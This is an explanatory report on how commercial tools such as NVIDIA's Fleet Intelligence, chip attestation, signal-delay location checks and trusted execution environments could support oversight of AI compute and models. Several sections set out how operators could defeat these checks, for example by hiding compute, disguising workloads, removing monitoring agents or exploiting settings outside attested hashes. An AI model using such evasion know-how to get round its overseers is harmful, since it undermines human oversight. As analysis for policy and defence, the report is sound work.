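# When commercial demand builds the infrastructure later used for AI oversight

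## What overseers need to know, and why companies build tools that could tell them

Fleet Intelligence is a free program from NVIDIA, the AI chipmaker, that lets data centre owners monitor the temperature, power draw and faults of their chips. When the program became generally available in May 2026, NVIDIA pitched it as a way to catch failing parts early and get a better return on each chip. On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the program, to help combat smuggling.

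Other products of the AI industry could also end up being used for oversight. Oversight of AI means that someone other than the team that builds or runs a system checks that people develop and use it within agreed limits. The overseer may be a regulator, an outside auditor or a treaty inspector. The operator, the company that runs the chips or serves the model, holds most of the evidence an overseer would want, and already collects a lot of it for its own reasons. When does commercial demand produce what an overseer needs, and what does it leave out?

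In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) argues that governments are unlikely to force auditing on AI companies quickly because so much money is at stake. Gloria Z is still hopeful, because customers already pay for products whose makers have to prove what their machines do, and an overseer could add its own checks to that equipment. Ansari (2026) is warier in *Beyond Training*, a survey of twenty ways to oversee AI models in use, because a large provider selling the underlying technology shows that it exists, but not that it would withstand someone trying to defeat it.

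### Three jobs of oversight

Ansari divides the work into monitoring, verification and enforcement.

- Monitoring produces evidence about what a system or chip is doing: a cloud provider logs how many chips a customer rents, and for how long.
- Verification gives an outsider grounds to believe that evidence: an inspector checks the log against the data centre's electricity meter.
- Enforcement changes what happens next: the provider cuts off a customer who trains a very large model without the notice that the law demands.

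Ordinary business requires a lot of monitoring but less verification. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), verification takes more effort because the provider has to check something rather than only collect records. Suppose a law requires developers to report any training run above a certain size, and a customer that rented thousands of chips declares that it trained several small models. To verify this, the provider would have to compare the declaration with the chips' actual activity and flag any mismatch.

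Researchers have used a dataset of more than 3,000 computing jobs to build classifiers that distinguish AI workloads across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubt the classifiers would be as accurate in a working data centre, because the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves and on few types of hardware. Even a 5% error rate would wrongly flag about 500 jobs in a data centre with 10,000 jobs, ten of them reportable. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against customers who disguise their work.

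Heim and colleagues also argue for clearly distinguishing verification from enforcement. A government may order a cut-off based on police intelligence that the provider never saw, and a confirmed violation may lead to a fine or a report to the authorities rather than a cut-off.

### Five questions to put to a commercial tool

A tool can monitor superbly and still leave an overseer with very little. These questions help to find out why:

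1. What fact does it record?
2. How much of the relevant activity does it cover?
3. Who could falsify it?
4. Who may read it?
5. Who can switch it off, or delete what it has stored?

Coverage is the share of activity that a record captures, and even small gaps in it can matter a great deal. Gloria Z gives the example of a data centre with 10,000 chips, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second, whose owner hides 1% of their operations. The hidden share is 10¹⁷ operations a second, so it reaches 10²⁴ operations in 10⁷ seconds, a little under four months. That total is the "strict threshold" in a treaty proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US group that wants an international halt to the building of superintelligence.

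Judging whether a record could be falsified requires a threat model, which is an account of whom a tool is meant to withstand and what they are assumed able to do. Heim and colleagues examined what a dishonest customer could do to each of the records that cloud providers keep. Customers can fake much of the information about who they are, but hours of chip use are very hard or impossible for them to alter because the provider counts them. A customer could also change how its work runs so that power and network traffic readings look like those of some other task, though this would probably slow the work down.

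All of that assumes the customer is the one who might cheat. If the company that owns the chips also trains the model, as Google and Meta do, the party with the motive to cheat also keeps the records. Gloria Z describes the commercial adversary as a service provider that wants to cut corners. A treaty inspector would face a more powerful one, a government with physical access to the chips and leverage over the firms that make them.

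An invented example shows how the answers can differ for a customer and an overseer. An insurer pays an AI company to use a language model. Its October bill lists 400 million tokens (fragments of words) of input at $3 a million ($1,200) and 40 million tokens of output at $15 a million ($600), for a total of $1,800. For a customer, this is about as good as records get. The finance department can charge the $1,800 to the claims department, which used the model, and ask why the bill is double September's. It can also audit the total by adding up the token counts returned with each request, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all provide, according to Ansari.

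Now suppose an insurance regulator wants to know whether the model is rejecting claims that no human has looked at. The bill can't show this, because it records only quantity and price, which don't depend on what the text is for. It also covers only one account with one provider, so it misses claims that staff paste into personal accounts and any model that the insurer runs on its own servers. The total is hard to falsify because the insurer wants it low and the provider wants it high, but they have no such conflict over a record of what the model was used for.

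The regulator also needs the insurer's consent or a legal power to see the bill. It could answer the question from the text behind the bill, but that text may no longer be available by then. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and it offers a zero data retention option, under which it does not store a customer's prompts and outputs.

A different bill, the invoice for rented chips, would be quite useful to an overseer looking for large training runs. Say a developer rents 20,000 chips for 60 days, and each chip can do at most 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sixty days is about 5.2 million seconds, so the developer performed at most about 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The invoice shows only that the developer could have trained such a model, but Heim and colleagues consider that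 a reasonable ground for a closer look, and the provider already has the data.

### Why companies build such tools

The motives vary, and several of them often lie behind one product:

- Billing. A provider has to count what it sells.
- Reliability. One hotspot or faulty chip can slow a customer's job and make the operator miss its service commitments, so operators want telemetry, the measurements that machines report automatically.
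- Customer privacy. Apple, WhatsApp, Google and the start-up Tinfoil have designed AI services around trusted execution environments, parts of a chip whose memory the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. They want to prove to users that they cannot see their data.
- Trade secrets. A developer that puts its model on someone else's machines wants assurance that their owner can't copy it.
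- Fraud. Stolen payment cards and abused accounts cost providers money, which is one reason they collect names, card details and internet addresses.
- Brand. A newspaper or a camera maker wants the public to be able to tell its pictures from fakes.
- Sales to regulated buyers. Hospitals, banks and government agencies ask suppliers for evidence of good practice. Anthropic, for one, publishes a list of certifications that includes FedRAMP High, a US government standard for cloud security.

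What a tool records tends to depend on why it was built. Billing tools record exact quantities but almost nothing about what the usage was for. Reliability tools take detailed measurements, but their designers can assume the owner is honest, since owners gain nothing by falsifying their own maintenance data. Customers who care about privacy demand proof of what a machine is running, which an overseer could reuse, but they also demand that no outsider see the content, which an overseer might need.

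Law, research and expected regulation also influenced what companies built, alongside commercial demand. Cloud providers keep some records because the law requires it. Model cards, short documents in which developers describe a model's intended uses, test results and limits, began among researchers. A US executive order of October 2023 called on cloud companies to check the identity of foreign customers. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules in early 2024, and the next administration revoked the order in January 2025. A provider that tightened its checks while the order was in force may have done so to stop customers using stolen cards, to prepare for the expected rule, or both.

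Fleet Intelligence is also hard to classify. In December 2025 NVIDIA described the service as an optional aid to uptime and energy budgets. In the same announcement, the company said its chips have no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. That assurance reads like a response to a political argument, since an engineer worried about overheating would be unlikely to ask for it.

If a company built a tool because it expected a law to require it, the tool is poor evidence that customer demand supplies oversight, and the company may stop maintaining it once the law looks unlikely. The origin of each tool therefore needs to be checked separately.

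### Hashes, signatures, certificates and attestation

Many of the tools that could support verification use the same few pieces of cryptography.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, computed with a public formula that turns a file of any length into a number of fixed size. With SHA-256, a common formula, the number has 64 hexadecimal digits. The hash of "hello" starts with 2cf24dba, and capitalising the H changes the start to 185f8db3. Nobody has published a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, or to work back from the hash to a long, unpredictable file. An overseer can therefore hold the hash of a file it has never seen, and recognise the file if the operator produces it a year later.

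*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) applies the idea to a whole data centre. A device at the boundary would hash and timestamp all traffic in and out. If an inspector asked, the operator would have to show that its declared work matched the stored hashes.

A digital signature ties a file to whoever holds a secret number, the private key. In an example with small numbers, a chip's private key is 7, its public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the software it has just loaded has the hash 4. The chip raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. An inspector, who knows only the public key, raises 16 to the 3rd power, gets 4,096, divides by 33 and finds the remainder 4, which matches the hash that the chip reported. If the operator loads other software, with the hash 5, and attaches the old signature,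 the inspector still gets 4 and sees the mismatch. With numbers this small, anyone could work out the private key from the public one, but real keys of this type run to hundreds of digits. Many chips use a different kind of arithmetic for the same purpose.

NVIDIA's release notes describe an option in Fleet Intelligence that lets customers request an inventory of their chips as a PDF signed by the company. An official who receives the PDF from a customer can tell whether anyone has edited it since NVIDIA signed it, but can't tell from the signature whether the inventory was complete in the first place.

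The inspector still has to know that the pair 33 and 3 belongs to a real chip and not to a laptop in the operator's office. The manufacturer therefore issues a certificate, a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given chip. The manufacturer's signing key may have its own certificate, signed with another key, and so on, forming a certificate chain that leads up to a root key the inspector already trusts.

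Attestation combines these pieces into a statement, signed by a chip, about the chip's identity and the software it has loaded. As the machine starts, it hashes each layer of software and stores the results, which engineers call measurements. On request, the chip signs the measurements along with a fresh random number from the inspector, so that the operator can't pass off an old report as new. The inspector follows the certificate chain, checks the signature and compares the measurements with the values that approved software should produce. In the toy example, 4 is on the approved list, so the chip passes. Fleet Intelligence runs this kind of check daily or on demand, and NVIDIA does the comparison and returns a pass or a fail.

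A pass covers only what went into the hash. An operator can use a setting outside the hashed files to change how the program behaves without changing the report. Gloria Z notes that the security firm Trail of Bits heavily emphasized such gaps in its audit of WhatsApp's private AI system. A hash also identifies a program but does not show what the program does, so someone has to read the source code and confirm that it compiles to the program with that hash. The certificate chain ultimately depends on trust in the manufacturer, because anyone who could issue certificates in its name could produce valid reports for chips that do not exist.

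## Chip fleet monitoring used to check where AI chips are

The United States bars sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. But the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes the export rules, has no reliable way to know where chips end up, according to Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. Smugglers usually have a shell company or distributor in a third country, such as Malaysia, import the chips legally, relabel them and send them to China. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), says in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

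NVIDIA is better placed than BIS to track the chips. It knows who bought them, and it gets regular reports through Fleet Intelligence from the chips that customers enrol.

### How an uptime tool became an export check

Politicians asked for location checks before NVIDIA offered any. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, and members of both parties introduced a matching bill in the House. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS, the original bill would require exporters to equip high-performance AI chips with "chip security mechanisms", such as periodic check-ins with a server, and to report credible evidence of diversion. In July the White House's AI Action Plan called for exploring location features on AI chips. By August, US authorities had secretly put tracking devices into some high-risk shipments, according to a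 Reuters story quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

Chinese officials questioned the security of NVIDIA's chips, apparently because of the bill. NVIDIA answered that the chips had no kill switches or backdoors, and repeated this when it announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025.

In the announcement, NVIDIA presented the program as optional maintenance software and did not mention exports. But a program that shows an owner its chips by data centre can also indicate which country they are in. NVIDIA confirmed this to Reuters but would not elaborate on whether the technology could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). NVIDIA described the program the same way at its general release in May 2026.

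Enrolment became compulsory in two steps. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes an early November 2026 Bloomberg report that computing providers in Southeast Asia had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official NVIDIA partners. On November 30, NVIDIA announced the wider requirement for neoclouds outside the United States.

BIS had issued its remote access rule earlier that month. Chinese companies can use restricted chips without importing them by renting time on servers in another country, and BIS wants to stop this. Companies now need a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). NVIDIA said it would apply the rule worldwide.

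Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, was due before Congress the day after the November 30 announcement. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress*, notes that Bloomberg's reporters saw the new policy as a shift from NVIDIA's past opposition to tighter controls. On December 3 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with NVIDIA chips into China. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, reports that he also said the company had developed Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling". A year earlier NVIDIA had described the same product as a way to maximise uptime.

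Customers wanted the monitoring. Cloud companies including Lambda and IREN tried the product before its release, and Lambda's chief scientific officer praised its alerts for catching early signs of failure. To build the product, NVIDIA drew on its experience running hundreds of thousands of GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) in its own cloud. NVIDIA also benefits, because it collects anonymous data on faults across the enrolled machines and plans to use the data to predict failures.

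The location check is harder to attribute to customer demand. The owner of a data centre already knows where it is, and needs software only to prove it to someone who doubts it. Some private demand for such proof exists. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* cites worries about counterfeit chips alongside export controls. But most demand seems to come from the export rules. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his firm would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval for GPUs. The prospect of a law also attracted other sellers. In ASF and GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026), GeoComply, which sells location checks, urged Congress to pass the bill.

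Demand for reliability probably led NVIDIA to build the software, and political pressure probably led to its use for checking chip locations and made it compulsory. It is uncertain how much the bill influenced the first version. NVIDIA announced the product seven months after Cotton introduced the bill, which is long enough for Congress to have affected the design, but the company would have had good reasons to build a monitoring product anyway.

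### What happens when the software checks a chip

1. The operator installs an agent, a small program that runs in the background, on each server that holds GPUs. NVIDIA publishes the agent's source code, so an operator can see what it collects.
2. The agent reads telemetry from the server, the GPUs and the links between them, including power draw, temperature, utilisation and memory errors. It sends these readings to NVIDIA's cloud service, and it cannot change any settings on the machine.
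3. The agent asks the GPU for an attestation of its firmware, the low-level software that starts the chip.
4. The agent sends the attestation to an NVIDIA service, which compares it with reference values that NVIDIA produced when it built the firmware. The operator sees the pass or fail next to the chip in its inventory.

A pass is good evidence that a genuine NVIDIA chip with unaltered firmware produced the report. This helps against smuggling, because a trader could otherwise sell the real chips and leave behind a computer that imitates them.

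The inventory groups machines into "compute zones", which NVIDIA defines as machines enrolled in the same physical or cloud location, but neither of the company's two product posts describes a way to measure that location. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system uses server telemetry and communication delay to judge whether chips are at authorised sites. Delay is better evidence than the operator's word, which is all an overseer would have if the location came only from what the operator entered at enrolment.

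### What signal delay can prove

An overseer can work out the greatest distance a chip could be from a "landmark server", a trusted computer at a known place. The server sends the chip a fresh random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server times the round trip. Light in glass fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within 5 × 200 = 1,000 km of the server. Each millisecond of round trip adds 100 km to the greatest possible distance.

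The table applies this to a landmark server in Singapore. Shenzhen, the Chinese city where vendors have openly sold smuggled chips, is about 2,600 km from Singapore.

| Round trip | Greatest possible distance | Could the chip be in Shenzhen? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | No |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | No |
| 26 ms | 2,600 km | Only just |
| 40 ms | 4,000 km | Yes |

The signature prevents a computer near the server from replying in the chip's place. The nearby computer could only forward the message to the real chip and wait for the answer, so the round trip would still include the whole distance to the chip.

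Real connections are slower than the ideal because cables take detours, network equipment holds messages in queues, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. If these delays take up 4 of the 10 milliseconds, the chip is actually within 600 km, but the server's measurement can only show that it is within 1,000 km. That limit is still correct, though less precise. Radio signals travel through air faster than signals in cables, at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a very cautious overseer would set the limit for a 10-millisecond reply at 1,500 km, which still excludes Shenzhen.

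A short delay can show that a chip is near a server, because no signal travels faster than light. A long delay does not show that the chip is far away, because a busy network or an owner who holds back the reply can delay it by any amount. For example, a chip in the same building as the Singapore server could take 40 milliseconds to answer. A slow reply therefore means that the owner has not yet proved that the chip is in Singapore, but it does not prove that the chip is in China.

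An overseer therefore has to require owners to prove where their chips are, and treat a missing proof as a reason to investigate. It also needs servers close to every place where chips may legitimately be. A server in Frankfurt couldn't confirm that a chip is in Singapore, about 10,000 km away. Even over a perfect connection, the round trip would take 100 milliseconds, which is also long enough for a signal to reach Shenzhen and return.

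IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* compared delay-based location with other methods in 2024. Satellite positioning is accurate to between 3 and 100 metres, but the signals may not reach chips inside a data centre and can be faked with about $200 of equipment. Delay locates a chip to within roughly 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the method. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimates that the best accuracy is about 20 miles (32 km), according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two neighbouring data centres it is in.

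Delay is also harder to fake, though IAPS considers it vulnerable to technically advanced adversaries. Some systems locate chips more precisely by assuming that messages travel at normal internet speeds, but someone with an unusually fast private line could cause them to give a wrong location. A system that relies only on the speed of light avoids this weakness, but it can only place a chip within a larger circle.

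### Costs, feasibility and who should run the servers

The most thorough assessment so far is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, which Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published in September 2026. They judged methods of checking location on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. Signal delay (which they call ping-based verification) and physical inspection did best. They rated signal delay as more robust than inventory software, video inspections or having owners mail chips in. They found it cheaper than site visits, and easier to extend as the number of chips grows. They prefer a system that uses signal delay to generate leads and inspectors to follow them up.

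CSET gives such a system lukewarm support. It expects the system to help enforcement by producing leads and making smuggling more expensive, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". But it also finds significant shortcomings that it thinks have had too little attention. It advises letting companies try different methods first, after which BIS could decide whether to mandate one.

IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer cites another IAPS estimate, of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. Renting cloud servers might reduce that cost, since a demonstration with NVIDIA's H100 chips used servers from Google. None of these estimates appears to include the inspectors that CSET considers necessary. Even so, they are small compared with the $300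 million value of the more than 8,000 chips that, according to AI Frontiers, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

The chip industry questioned whether the checks would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that NVIDIA's representatives had responded to the idea in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America. The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation.

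Foster is not a neutral source, but NVIDIA's conduct supports the account. Eighteen days after the interview, the company announced that it would require overseas neoclouds to use a location tool. The two sides may also have been thinking of different tasks. It is much easier to report which country a cooperative customer's chips are in than to find chips that somebody is hiding.

In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (2025), Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist on AI policy, argues against tracking. He says that attackers could manipulate beacons or "call home" features, and that the records would show where sensitive computers are. Law-abiding companies would bear the cost while smugglers kept using intermediaries. A chip's location also means little on its own, since a GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to Beijing.

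Some of these objections apply less to signal delay than to other kinds of tracking. Hoefer argues that people can easily route location pings through other computers, but a detour adds time, so it can't make a distant chip look close. Measuring delay doesn't require a satellite receiver or reveal an exact address. The objection about records applies more strongly to Fleet Intelligence itself, which also collects data on the machines' usage and health. Hoefer is right, however, that location alone does not identify the user.

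NVIDIA has worried about losing foreign customers' trust and, as a result, market share. Transformer notes the argument that customers who dislike tracked American chips might turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, though Huawei remained far behind in quality and scale. Resellers have a more immediate worry. Rudometkin told Martin that the new export rules are another hurdle for honest buyers in Malaysia who have already passed background checks.

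CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS operate both the landmark servers and the servers that collect reports, to avoid conflicts of interest. In Fleet Intelligence, by contrast, NVIDIA itself sells the chips, runs the service that receives the reports and decides whether each chip passes. If NVIDIA finds that a customer has diverted chips, it may lose the customer and have to admit that its earlier assurances were wrong.

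Huang told senators that NVIDIA stopped selling chips to Megaspeed, a Singapore company, in June 2025 after inspecting its data centres. The inspectors had come to suspect that Megaspeed did not want them to see some of the boxes. Mollman reports that Huang also defended earlier statements that NVIDIA had found no evidence of diversion, and said he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips. An independent inspector might have reached the same view, but would have had no sales at stake. It also took a visit to raise the suspicion, which supports CSET's case for combining delay with inspections.

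Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, asked at the hearing whether American companies can handle such sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Under the new requirement, customers can use Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Voltgrid News notes that NVIDIA's announcement did not state whether BIS would receive data outside those audits.

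### Chips that Fleet Intelligence does not cover

NVIDIA says that Fleet Intelligence monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. Its announcement gives no total for the GPUs in use, so it is not enough on its own to calculate the share monitored. NVIDIA's own cloud has hundreds of thousands of GPUs, so Fleet Intelligence may monitor fewer GPUs than that one cloud contains.

The new requirement should increase the number of monitored chips, but smuggled chips are the least likely to be included. Smugglers typically divert chips in transit, before anyone has installed the monitoring agent, and a data centre in China that has bought smuggled chips has no reason to install it.

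The tool could still help to catch such chips if someone compared its inventory with sales records. Say NVIDIA sells 8,000 chips to a neocloud in Malaysia, and six months later 7,400 of them report from there. The inventory would show only 7,400 healthy chips, but comparing it with the invoice would show that 600 are missing. Some may be faulty, in storage or on servers without the agent, but an inspector could ask to see them. This requires an up-to-date list of where each chip should be. IAPS recommends a central chip registry, and CSET wants a single body to remain responsible for knowing a chip's intended location even after several changes of owner.

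Another gap is that Fleet Intelligence monitors Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but offers attestation only for the two newer generations. This excludes the H100, a Hopper chip that vendors were selling in Shenzhen. The H100's hardware seems able to support attestation, because the H100 demonstration relied on the chips' ability to prove their identity.

The operator being checked also installs the software and controls the server it runs on, which matters little for maintenance but is a weakness in an export check. NVIDIA describes signatures on the firmware measurements but not on the rest of the telemetry, so a dishonest operator might be able to alter other readings before they leave the server. An operator could also remove the software. NVIDIA would then notice that the reports had stopped, but it could not tell from that alone whether the chips had moved, broken down or lost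 their connection.

Some data centres stay off the internet for legitimate reasons such as security. The agent has to reach NVIDIA's cloud service, and delay measurement needs a live connection to a landmark server, so neither can check chips at these sites. An overseer would have to visit the sites or accept records it cannot test remotely.

Even if monitoring covered every chip, it would not show who was using them. A GPU in an approved data centre in Singapore can pass every check while training a model for a company in China. BIS aimed its remote access rule at such arrangements, but enforcing it will require evidence about customers as well as chips.

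The consequences of failing a check are also unclear. The agent can't disable or slow down a chip, and NVIDIA has not said when the requirement starts, which chip generations it covers or what will happen to neoclouds that refuse, according to Voltgrid News. NVIDIA could presumably stop selling to them, as it did with Megaspeed, but that would not affect chips they already have.

### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

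Congress may soon settle some of these questions. On December 3 Scott agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other export bills to the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the three bills needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). As of December 4 congressional leaders had not released the final text, and neither chamber had voted on the package.

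According to Faisal, the act would make the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent overseas. Which one it chooses could matter a lot to NVIDIA, whose product already offers inventory monitoring.

The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gave Commerce a similar choice. Its options, of which there were about four, included signal delay and periodic on-site audits (Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" does not mean random, and that an operator who knows when inspectors are coming can move things out of sight. The committee's version also gave Commerce up to a year to impose the requirement, compared with 180 days in the 2025 bill.

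Neither option would let the government switch off a chip found in the wrong country. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he plans to introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require anyone operating an advanced GPU to have a licence.

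## Confidential computing used to verify what a data centre runs

An overseer who knows where every chip is may still not know what the chips are running. Fleet Intelligence checks a chip's firmware, but the same firmware could support a hospital's appointment system or a banned training run. Confidential computing runs programs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), which protects data while it is in use and lets an outsider check which software the machine has loaded.

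### Who pays for it

Cloud customers buy confidential computing because they rent machines from a host whose administrators could otherwise read anything in memory. Early TEEs such as Intel's SGX, launched in 2015, had little memory and needed software written specifically for them. Newer processors from Intel and AMD can protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others, and most programs can run inside one without changes. Google, Microsoft and Tencent rent out these confidential virtual machines.

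Other buyers want to protect something from a business partner. Developers that use other companies' servers want to protect their models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, and medical researchers want to protect patient data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks, has tested encrypted medical imaging models inside a Google trusted execution environment (TEE).

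WhatsApp encrypts messages so that its owner, Meta, can't read them. Meta wanted to use large language models to summarise these messages, but phones aren't powerful enough to run the models. Sending readable messages to Meta's servers would have broken WhatsApp's main promise to its users, so Meta built Private Processing, which runs the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE) that Meta's own staff aren't supposed to be able to see inside.

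Confidential computing slows an H100 by less than 5%, according to an NVIDIA figure cited by Trask and colleagues. A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof can also prove which model produced an answer, without special hardware, but Gloria Z notes that it slows the model by several orders of magnitude.

### One private request, step by step

Suppose a WhatsApp user asks for a summary of 40 unread messages. Most of the steps below come from *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper that Meta last updated in October 2026.

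1. **Start-up.** As the virtual machine starts, the server's AMD processor hashes its firmware, the core of its operating system and its start-up settings. Each layer of software then checks the next one before handing over control, up to the application and the model.
2. **GPU check.** The virtual machine asks the NVIDIA GPU for an attestation of its own and compares it with NVIDIA's reference values. If they don't match, the virtual machine shuts down.
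3. **Release of keys.** Meta owns both the model and the servers. Where the model belongs to another company, Gloria Z recommends that the owner send the weights encrypted, and release the key only after checking the attestation.
4. **Routing.** The phone sends its request through a relay run by Fastly, an outside company, which removes the user's internet address. Meta then picks a server without knowing who is asking, so it can't steer one person's messages to a compromised machine.
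5. **Attestation.** The phone sends a fresh random number. The TEE creates a new pair of keys, and the AMD processor signs a report containing the measurements, the random number and a hash of the new public key.
6. **The phone's check.** The app follows the certificate chain to AMD's root key, checks that the processor has recent security patches, and looks for proof that Cloudflare, another outside company, has logged the software's hashes. If any check fails, the phone sends no messages.
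7. **Encrypted session.** The phone and the TEE agree on an encryption key that Meta doesn't have, and the phone sends the 40 messages.
8. **From CPU to GPU.** Software in the virtual machine encrypts the data again and places them in a shared area of memory. The GPU collects them, decrypts them and runs the model.
9. **Reply.** The TEE encrypts the summary, sends it to the phone and keeps no copy.

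The hash of the public key in step 5 ensures that only the machine holding the matching private key can open the session. Without the hash, Meta could forward a genuine report from a TEE and then receive the messages on an ordinary server.

Step 8 is fairly new, since the H100 was the first GPU to support confidential computing. NVIDIA has published little about how it works, so for *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) pieced the design together from patents, talks and their own experiments. The GPU can set aside most of its memory, for example 90%, as a protected region that the host can't read or write directly. The cable between the CPU and the GPU remains exposed, so data must be encrypted before crossing it.

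Some information can still leave the TEE. If a user's question needs recent news, the model may write a web search of up to 100 characters and send it to Meta's ordinary servers in readable form, though without the user's identity. Users can switch this off. A valid attestation therefore shows that the approved program controls what leaves the TEE, not that all data stay inside.

### The case for reusing the check

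Gloria Z's argument starts from step 6. An auditor could request the same report the phone requests and make the same comparison, without seeing anyone's messages. A company that already offers private AI could let the auditor do this for all its servers, for much less than it would cost to build an inspection system from scratch.

The auditor could also ask for extra rules in the attested program. Gloria Z suggests the program could pass every prompt through a safety filter, check that the user has permission, and record each request's computing use in a log that the operator can't secretly edit.

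For example, a regulator might require a medical chatbot to screen every conversation for signs of self-harm. The regulator would read the source code, confirm that no conversation can skip the screening, compile the code and record its hash. From then on, it would only have to compare that hash with the ones in the attestations from the company's servers, and would never have to read a patient's conversation. If the company removed the screening, the hash would change.

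Gloria Z thinks safety often doesn't require anyone to read private chats, because an auditor can check how a system handles data without looking at the data. An auditor could use the same method to check that a government isn't using an AI service for surveillance.

Meta already has Cloudflare log a hash of each important component of its system, including the thresholds for its automated integrity checks, so outsiders can tell when one changes. Meta lets eligible researchers examine the programs, but keeps the models and their standing instructions private. An overseer could therefore learn that Meta had replaced its model, but would need another source to tell whether the new one was more dangerous.

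### Two pilots with AI evaluators

Outside evaluators have used TEEs to test models. An evaluator wants to keep its test questions secret, because a developer that sees them could train on them, even by accident, and make the score meaningless. Trask and colleagues cite work by Xu and others that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models. The developer, in turn, doesn't want to hand over its weights. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that people have paid too little attention to the evaluator's privacy, and that an evaluation is hard to trust without it.

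In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tested secure enclaves for AI evaluation with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the partners used stand-ins for their real secrets. Anthropic provided GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, and the institute provided five rows of a biology dataset called CAMEL-bio. They ran the test on an NVIDIA H100 and an AMD processor in Microsoft's cloud.

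Each side first published a mock version of its material with invented contents. A researcher used these to write the test code, which both sides reviewed and approved. The TEE then received the model and the data, ran the test, sent the researcher the result and shut down.

The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, including 1 minute and 11 seconds to move the files, run the test and return the result. The participants spent nearly all the rest agreeing on what to run, even though everyone was on the same call. They also found the technical detail hard to follow and asked for something as simple as the padlock icon in a web browser.

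The pilot showed that two organisations could jointly approve a test and run it in a GPU's TEE, but not whether either would trust the TEE with real secrets. The researcher could also see GPT-2's whole design, which a developer would want to hide for a commercial model.

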